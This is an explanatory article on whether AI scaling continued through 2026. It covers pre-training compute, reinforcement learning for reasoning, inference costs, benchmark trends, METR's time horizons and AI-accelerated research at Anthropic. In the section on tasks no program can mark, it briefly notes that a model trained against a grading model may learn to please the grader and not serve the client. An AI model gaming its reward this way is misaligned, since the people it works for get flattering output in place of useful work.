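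OpenAI could in theory have done both, by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that the experiments would have taken too long while Anthropic was ahead in coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have meant a run of about 10^27 FLOP. That would take at least 200,000 processors and probably more, You told Transformer. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, many of which it needed to serve customers and run experiments. Tying up half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he said.

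By You's calculations, keeping to the old schedule of releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require a company to increase its computing capacity tenfold every year. He considers that unrealistic, and Pesenti said in 2019 that nobody could keep up the same growth rate. With a new model every three years, capacity would have to grow about fivefold a year, which You thinks might be feasible.

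GPT-5's reception is therefore not evidence that larger models had stopped improving. OpenAI's decision is evidence that in 2025 an extra dollar brought larger gains when spent on post-training than on pre-training. For a manager deciding where to spend, that is a limit on returns, and it is close to what Pesenti meant by weighing costs against benefits. The limit could be temporary. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up", because companies would return to it once the cheap gains from reasoning ran out.

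### Llama 4 and Grok 4

Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Meta went further with Llama 4 Behemoth, which it previewed in April 2025 while the model was still training, but Behemoth did not clearly beat the best models from other companies. xAI used even more compute to train Grok 4, which according to the publication Transformer wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, the CSET researcher who had estimated the cost of OpenAI's old compute trend, thought xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result".

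If compute were all that mattered, these two models should have been clearly ahead, so their results are evidence against the crudest version of the scaling argument. They are much weaker evidence about returns to scale, because Meta and xAI may have had worse data or methods than their rivals. Measuring the effect of the extra compute would require comparing each model with a smaller one that the same company built in the same way.

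### Gemini 3 and the meaning of "improving"

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, a year after Bloomberg's report about its predecessor. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, attributed its improvement over Gemini 2.5 to better pre-training and post-training. He wrote that the improvement was as big as any his team had seen, with "no walls in sight". His post appears in Kellogg (2025) and in Tunguz's *Gemini 3 proves pretraining scaling laws intact*.

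Vinyals was praising his own company's product, but Tunguz notes that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 19 of 20 benchmarks. Vinyals's post doesn't establish that Google achieved this by scaling, since he wrote of "improving" pre-training, which a team can also do with cleaner data or a better network design.

The two bloggers disagree about exactly this. Kellogg concludes that Gemini 3 is much larger than the previous version, because it did very well on a test of factual accuracy on which larger open models tend to score higher. Tunguz puts both versions at a trillion parameters, without giving a source. Google hasn't published the size of either. If Tunguz is right, his title is wrong, because a model that improves without growing shows that pre-training can get better but is no evidence for a law about size. (A larger training set would count as scaling too, but he doesn't claim that Google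 used one.)

### Small new models that beat large old ones

Sara Hooker, who used to run the AI company Cohere's research lab, makes a broader case against relying on size. In her 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, about laws that regulate AI models by their training compute, she asked whether bigger is always better. In the later *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changes quickly.

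Hooker's examples are pairs of models that anyone can download. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperforms Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from Abu Dhabi. Cohere's Aya 23, also with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model built by an international group of researchers. Dubach adds in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same pattern in two years of entries to a public leaderboard.

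Parameter counts exaggerate the contrast, because the newer models were trained on far more text. Meta trained its small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and about 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. It also used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, which was trained on only 366 billion tokens.

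Hooker still has a point, because the better model used only a fifth of Falcon's compute. Hoffmann's formula predicts a clearly lower loss for Falcon, but the other model's better data and training more than made up the difference. Compute is a poor guide for comparing models from different years and companies, and a law that treats it as a measure of ability will sometimes be badly wrong.

Her pairs can't show that size has stopped helping, though, because in each pair the larger model is also the older one. Meta released the small Llama 3 on the same day as a version with 70 billion parameters, and the larger one scored 82 per cent on MMLU while the smaller one scored 68. Better methods had reduced the resources needed to reach a given level, but applying them to a bigger model still produced a better one. Some small models are also capable partly because larger ones wrote or selected their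 training text. Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should then count towards the smaller one's total.

### How large are the models of 2026?

By 2026 the companies had the chips for much larger training runs, but they published even less about those runs. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release that spring because its abilities had increased so much. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed from Anthropic's total supply of compute that training the model took about 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as training Grok 4. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable estimate. Leaked material described Mythos as part of a new tier of models, larger than Opus.

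If Greenblatt is right, Mythos is the best sign so far that larger pre-training is producing gains again. But he inferred the size from what Anthropic could afford, and nobody outside the company can separate the effect of size from the effect of better methods. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be roughly in line with the long-term trend in training compute for 2026, so it wouldn't alone explain an unusually large jump in capability.

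OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the product of its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 processors at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That makes the run larger than GPT-4.5's, so Epoch AI was right to predict in 2025 that GPT-6 would use more compute. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and gives no figures for either. When Stratechery asked Brockman whether Astra was a newly pre-trained model and how big it was, he said the company wasn't talking about such details.

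The number of processors doesn't settle the question either. If 100,000 H100s ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 needed. With chips two and a half times as fast, the total would be about 8.6 × 10^26, and a longer run would pass 10^27. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted or how much of it was pre-training.

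## Did training models to reason remove the limit or postpone it?

Training models to reason postponed the limit. In 2024 OpenAI found a second way to improve models with more compute, and its initial spending on this method was so small that it could increase it tenfold several times without adding much to the total. By mid-2025, at least one company seems to have been spending too much on the method for that to remain true. Each further gain costs a multiple of the one before, as in pre-training, and running the models now accounts for a large part of the cost.

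### How a model learns to reason

To train a model to reason, a developer gives a pre-trained language model problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code with tests. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used a common form of this method in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. At each step, their model attempted 48 mathematics problems 16 times each. If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, so the problems have to suit its level.

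Reinforcement learning rewards a model for anything that leads to the right answer, including methods that nobody has shown it or written down, whereas pre-training rewards it for continuing a text as its author did. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, the model learned through reinforcement learning to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the first one failed.

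Models learn slowly through reinforcement learning, however. During pre-training, a model gets a correction at every token. In the experiments by Khatri's team, a model could write 12,000 tokens of reasoning and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord says in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that, for the same compute, reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pre-training does.

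### What a straight line costs

OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74 per cent with a single attempt at each. When OpenAI had o1 answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 83 per cent. With 1,000 attempts and a trained scoring program to choose among them, it reached 93 per cent. Raising the score from 74 to 93 per cent took about a thousand times as much inference compute, though later models have beaten 74 per cent with a single attempt.

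OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on this exam. One showed accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other with the compute the model used to think before answering. The points on both charts lay close to a straight line, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplied the compute by the same number. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that this is a very unusual kind of chart, and that steady progress on it requires exponentially more compute.

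The line has the form

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord found a later version that included them and measured the slopes. A hundred times more thinking took o1 from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. A hundred times more reinforcement learning took it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord rounds this to half the slope, or 15 points for each tenfold increase, and the table shows what both slopes imply.

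| Accuracy | Thinking compute | Reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 22 |
| 60% | 22 | 460 |
| 80% | 100 | 10,000 |

Halving the slope squares the factor by which compute must grow to produce the same gain. A model that thinks for longer needs 3.6 extra units of compute to gain its first 20 points and 78 to gain its last 20. Training for longer takes about 20 extra units for the first 20 points and more than 9,500 for the last 20.

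### Why it was cheap at first

OpenAI could afford a slope like that because it had initially spent so little on reinforcement learning. Suppose pre-training costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs 0.01. A tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, or 9 per cent. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 2, and a third raises it to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. After that, each tenfold increase raises the total almost tenfold.

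Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes a January 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working quickly to raise the sum to hundreds of millions and billions. Six months later xAI presented a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected that they might get another jump or two in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning, and then reach "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

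Ord also estimated how much more reinforcement-learning compute it would take to match the jump from one whole-numbered GPT to the next, which had required about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier studies suggested that a model needs roughly 1,000 times more inference compute to make up for 100 times less training. If reinforcement learning takes twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would need a million times more compute. For Grok 4, that would mean a million data centres as large as the 200,000-processor one used to train it.

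The figure of a million is much less certain than the argument about the small starting budget. One of the two earlier studies measured programs that play board games, and the doubling comes mainly from a single mathematics exam. Ord did find some support in data on o3, the successor to o1. In OpenAI's chart for o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a version of the exam from about 26 to 88 per cent, close to the slope he had measured for o1. With ten times o1's reinforcement learning, o3 also needed about a third as many tokens to do equally well.

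Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, calls this evidence thin and argues that the slope isn't fixed. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost, and the best method that Khatri's team tested had more than twice the slope of an older one. If a better method doubled the slope in Ord's calculation, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000 times. But Khatri's experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's, so nobody outside the companies knows whether they have achieved a similar improvement.

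### The largest public experiment

Khatri's team, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to find out how reinforcement learning scales. They ran most of their tests on a model with 8 billion parameters and about 52,000 mathematics problems, which it went through repeatedly. They kept back another 1,000 problems to measure its progress. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

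R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of the held-back problems that the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is its share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the team's best recipe. With that B, the model makes 90 per cent of its possible gain by three times M and 99 per cent by ten times M, so further compute adds little.

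That ceiling applies to one model, trained with one recipe on one set of problems. Calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling for an early recipe from 52 to 61 per cent. Letting the model reason for longer also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A larger Meta model overtook the small one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other changes to the recipe only got the model to roughly the same ceiling sooner. The team also found that some methods did better in short runs but worse in long ones, so a company that relied on a short experiment could choose the wrong method.

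To test the formula, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a run and then continued to 100,000. The model's scores closely followed the prediction. This is good evidence that a company can forecast a run twice as long as the one it has done, but weak evidence about a run a hundred times as long. Even the longest run was small by industry standards, probably using less than a thousandth of the compute that went into Grok 4.

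Later work makes the ceiling look harder to locate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that results usually flatten only at a late stage that most training runs never reach. Before then, a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which has no ceiling, fits the results about as well as an S-curve. Predictions for twice the compute held up well in mathematics but less well in coding and planning, where the results were noisier. A developer partway through a run therefore can't tell from the scores alone how much improvement is left.

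### The slowdown that was due in 2026

Soon after o3 came out in 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the compute used for reinforcement learning could not keep growing at its recent rate. OpenAI had used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. At that pace, reinforcement learning compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, while the total compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

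To estimate when reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the largest training runs, Epoch AI needed to know how much it already used, and companies had published very little about this. The best evidence was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model about as good as o1, whose reinforcement learning used an estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 FLOP in total, at least 170 times as much. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in about 7 to 11 months. Epoch AI concluded that the growth could slow to about fourfold a year "perhaps within a year", and that progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

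The first half of the forecast has almost certainly come true, although no company has published the figures that would confirm it. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. At those rates, neither company could have kept increasing its reinforcement learning compute a thousandfold a year once reinforcement learning had become a large part of training.

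Progress did not slow when expected. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. In April, three of the four measures of ability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. Scores on ARC's puzzle games rose sharply later, in July and September. Epoch AI had allowed for continued progress in 2025, when it wrote that better data and algorithms might be responsible for much of the improvement. Ord's forecast is also consistent with these results, since he expected another jump or two. Neither forecast is a reason to think that reinforcement learning had stopped producing gains by late 2026.

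### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

Ord worried more about the cost of using the models. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with its predecessor and found that training had made it only slightly better when both wrote equally long answers. Most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times longer. Those extra tokens add to the cost of every answer, unlike training, which a company pays for once.

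People who argue about this cost often measure different things. METR (2026) distinguishes the score an agent reaches with almost no spending limit from the amount it must spend to reach a fixed score. The first shows what the best models can do, and the second shows how quickly a known ability gets cheaper.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured both. They multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three tests by the prices charged between April 2024 and November 2025. The table shows how many times cheaper it became each year to reach the same score. The first column of figures includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

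| Test | Best value at the time | 90% range | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Competition mathematics (mock AIME) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 |

The team sums this up as a five- to tenfold fall each year. With only 13 data points, the range for software is wide enough to include no fall at all. Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold each year. Both can happen at once, because if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI.

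Epoch AI replied to Ord that the burden is temporary because the cost of a given level of performance is falling. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold, which implies that each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much, so token prices alone would not have shown the fall. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, and in September 2026 it published an estimate of 13-fold.

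Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. He combined 21,024 listed prices with a scale of ability built from 64 tests, and calculated how the price of a token changed for models of equal ability. That price fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a likely range of 10 to 59 per cent. Half of the fall happened in two months, and the price did not fall over the first seven months of 2026.

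The gap between these rates matters for Ord's argument. Suppose an ability is a hundred times too expensive for ordinary use. It would become affordable in two to three years if its price fell by a factor of five to ten each year, but would take nine years if the price fell by 40 per cent a year.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gundlach's team followed the best-value models on one test at a time, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. But even the cheapest models in the top quarter of Zhu's scale became only about 2.3 times cheaper a year. His figures are also for tokens, and as GPT-5.2 shows, the price of a task can fall much faster if newer models need fewer tokens. He tried to measure the price of a completed task as well, but he could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen, and he withdrew the result reported in an earlier version of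 the paper. His token counts all came from the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate of 13 times, so he could not check that estimate.

The tests may exaggerate the decline in price. Six of the nine that Zhu could check behaved differently for newer models, as they would if developers had trained on the questions. Without those six, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the price fell much more slowly by two of his three methods. Epoch AI has a similar concern about small models trained to imitate large ones, because they tend to do better on tests than in other work. So the price of a good test score has certainly fallen fast, and the price of useful work has probably fallen too, but nobody has measured well by how much.

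Some direct evidence also suggests that progress doesn't depend on ever more expensive answers. Redwood Research counted an AI's success on a task only if the AI cost less than a set fraction of what a person would charge, from a quarter down to one thirty-second. The length of task that models could complete grew about as fast under these limits as without them. Redwood acknowledges that models complete few of the longest tasks, and that the ones they do complete are probably the cheaper ones.

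### Work that no program can mark

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which isn't possible for most paid work. The first results showed signs of this limit. Human judges strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. On graduate-level science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics and 24 in chemistry, but only 8 in biology, where long calculations are less useful. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* found that o1 made far fewer mistakes when a task required a sequence of steps like those in its training.

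Khatri's team noticed something similar within mathematics. When they trained on only a few problems at a time, the model kept improving on held-back problems from the same collection but stopped improving on outside tests. Larger batches prevented this. Training on mathematics and code together improved performance in both, so the method works in more than one subject, but a program can check the answers in each.

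Developers can have a second model mark essays or legal advice, and Khatri and colleagues suggest studying how training with such markers scales. But the first model may learn to produce what the marker scores highly rather than what a client needs. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, including the two rated highest on its capabilities index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard it expects of an employee. This shows that the best scores on tests with an answer key still overstate what a model can do in an office. It doesn't show that reasoning training fails to carry over to such work, since earlier models might have done much worse.

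### Scaling or a new method?

Reasoning models involved both scaling and a change in training method. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Amodei as saying that reinforcement learning had become "a new focus of scaling". That fits the step from o1 to o3, when OpenAI raised the compute and the score rose along much the same trend. But to start that trend, OpenAI first had to change what the model was learning to do, because after years of larger pre-training runs GPT-4o could still solve only a few AIME problems.

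So the narrow claim, that size is enough, fails for AIME as it did for the MATH problems. The broad claim is stronger than before, because OpenAI built the new stage from ideas researchers already knew. Researchers got more out of the compute they had, as Pesenti expected, but companies then used the better method as a reason to buy more compute.

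## Has progress slowed by the measures available in 2026?

No broad measure of AI ability shows a slowdown in 2026, and some show progress speeding up. Most of these measures count success on tasks with clear answers, where training models to reason has helped most. There is much less evidence about ordinary work. The measures also don't show why models improved, so rising scores are evidence against a wall but not necessarily evidence that scaling suffices.

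### Many tests combined into one score

A single test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests. At its launch in October 2025, the index used at least four results for each model, from a pool of over three dozen tests. The pool now exceeds fifty, according to Globaia, which charts AI trends from published data.

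Models don't all take the same tests, and a plain average would favour the ones that took easy tests. Epoch AI therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. A model with capability C has this expected score on a test with difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B allow all three tests to be placed on the same scale.

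The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models mean anything. These are some of the record-holders in Epoch AI's table:

| Model | Released | Score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
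| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The record has risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Models that answer without first reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that the record rose 90 per cent faster afterwards.

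On the three measures of ability where progress had sped up by April, two separate straight lines did better than any other curve Epoch AI tried. That suggests progress sped up once and then continued at a steady pace, rather than getting faster and faster.

The latest record fits that pattern less well. Globaia reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. That is 24 points more than GPT-5 scored 15 months earlier, or a gain of about 19 points a year. At the earlier pace, the score would have been about 167. One model isn't enough to show whether the pace has changed again.

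Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests. GPT-4 scores 122 in Globaia's newer copy, four points lower than in the table, and that difference is larger than the gap between most record-holders and the models they replaced. A point also doesn't represent a fixed amount of useful ability, so a steady gain of 14 points a year could feel like a small improvement to one customer and a very large one to another.

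### Tasks timed in human hours

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. It doesn't measure how long the model works.

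No single test is easy enough for GPT-2, released in 2019, and hard enough for recent models, so METR combined three. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one has 66 small software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours.

The best horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. That is nearly 15 doublings, or one every 175 days on average. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. METR's January 2026 table gave 89 days since 2024, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Later starting dates give faster growth, as one would expect if progress has sped up, but they also leave fewer models to base the trend on.

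METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. When a model succeeds at almost everything, a few failures determine where the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent. The problem was already visible in late 2025, when The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. Shashwat Goel, a critic whom The Decoder cites, had counted only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours. A figure of 17 hours therefore shows that the models' abilities exceed what the test can reliably measure, but doesn't show by how much.

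The 50 per cent standard is also low for many jobs. Opus 4.5's horizon at 80 per cent success was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. If failure were equally likely in every minute of a task, the 80 per cent horizon would have been about an hour and a half. So nearly all of that model's improvement was in long tasks that it could not finish reliably. Reliability has since improved too. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

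Second Thoughts argues that people misread METR's time-horizon trend as a countdown to machines that can replace most office workers. METR's tasks come mainly from software and have results that can be scored. Even a reliable horizon of a week would not mean that a model could do a week's work in any job, because much of a job is finding out what the task is.

### Hard mathematics and computer security

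FrontierMath's hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that can take a mathematician weeks. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, missing one problem. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Vellum, which sells tools for AI developers, reproduces the scores from OpenAI's announcement, in which two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, scored 87.8 and 73.2 per cent.

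The scores of 5 and 97.6 per cent come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 was faulty and the best early model got no credit for any of those problems, its score without them would have been just under 9 per cent. The errors therefore explain very little of the rise.

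OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which is a reason for caution about Astra's score. Anthropic had no such arrangement, and its models still did far better than any model available in 2025.

Results in computer security have risen about as steeply. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could do about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that AI agents succeeded 93 per cent of the time on a different set of problems by early 2026, up from 15 per cent in 2024. These tests usually have a clear sign of success, such as a hidden code that the agent has to find, but real attackers also have to avoid being noticed.

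### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that a private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below twofold. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

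METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It fitted trends to the scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index. The scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards.

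Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the size of the speed-up depends on the method. The table adds two estimates that Anthropic published with its models, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, released and internal | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
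| The same with other companies' models added | 1.4 times |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic, with Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

METR thinks 1.4 might be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, because part of its progress would then have been catching up. Epoch AI's public scores suggest that it was behind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September 2025, 3.4 points below GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released a week later. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record, 15.6 points above Sonnet 4.5, a pace of about 22 points a year. Without the 3.4 points of catching up, the pace would be about 18, still faster than the 14 for the field as a whole. Both scores are uncertain by a few points, so this is only a rough check.

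The answer depends heavily on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change in the underlying pace. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors move faster. The company was about to sell shares to the public and had a reason to want an impressive figure, but its own August estimate of the speed-up was lower than METR's. METR thinks the August report understated the speed-up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

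### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so faster scaling can't be the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but calls that figure very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

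Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls they estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers very little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR had also found such estimates to be wrong in its own 2025 trial, where experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower, though they were using much weaker models.

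The amount of code employees produce is a more objective measure, but it's hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He has to assume that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

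Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work of making its models is done by AI. It divided this work into 378 kinds of task and rated AI's part in each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Globaia reports that the share of work Claude led, meaning that it did most of a task and a person approved the result, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Nothing was fully automated. Claude helped to produce the ratings, but they exactly matched employees' ratings 59 per cent of the time, while two employees matched each other only 35 per cent of the time.

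That is a rapid change in who does the work, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI does a quarter of the tasks instantly and people do the rest as before, the whole job takes three-quarters of the time. Epoch AI's own map of this work suggests that people still choose the research questions and decide how to divide the compute, while AI only helps them think.

### The case that the loop is weak

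In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than the tests, and he reads OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat.

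A simplified version of the calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose each unit of progress speeds up research enough to bring r further units. The total is then

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r would have to be 5 to 10 times larger to reach 1, it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only 11 to 25 per cent to progress. METR's finding implies more. For AI alone to make progress 1.7 times as fast, r would have to be about 0.4. That is still well short of 1, but r could rise as models take over more of the research.

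Naam published his essay in September, before METR's report, and denied in one heading that there are signs of acceleration. That claim looks weaker now, at least for Anthropic. His main claim, that no runaway growth is under way, is still compatible with METR's numbers, because a single jump to a faster pace would so far have produced the same data as a loop that keeps strengthening. Test scores can also rise fast while results on real research tasks stay flat. METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and warns that these may exaggerate the improvement.

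### Two reports from Stanford

Two Stanford reports published in 2026 seem to disagree about scaling. The summary of April's AI Index, an annual collection of data, describes capabilities as advancing quickly. AI agents' success rate on a test of real command-line tasks rose from 20 per cent in 2025 to 77.3 per cent. The panel behind AI100, a study that Stanford repeats every five years, said in November that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

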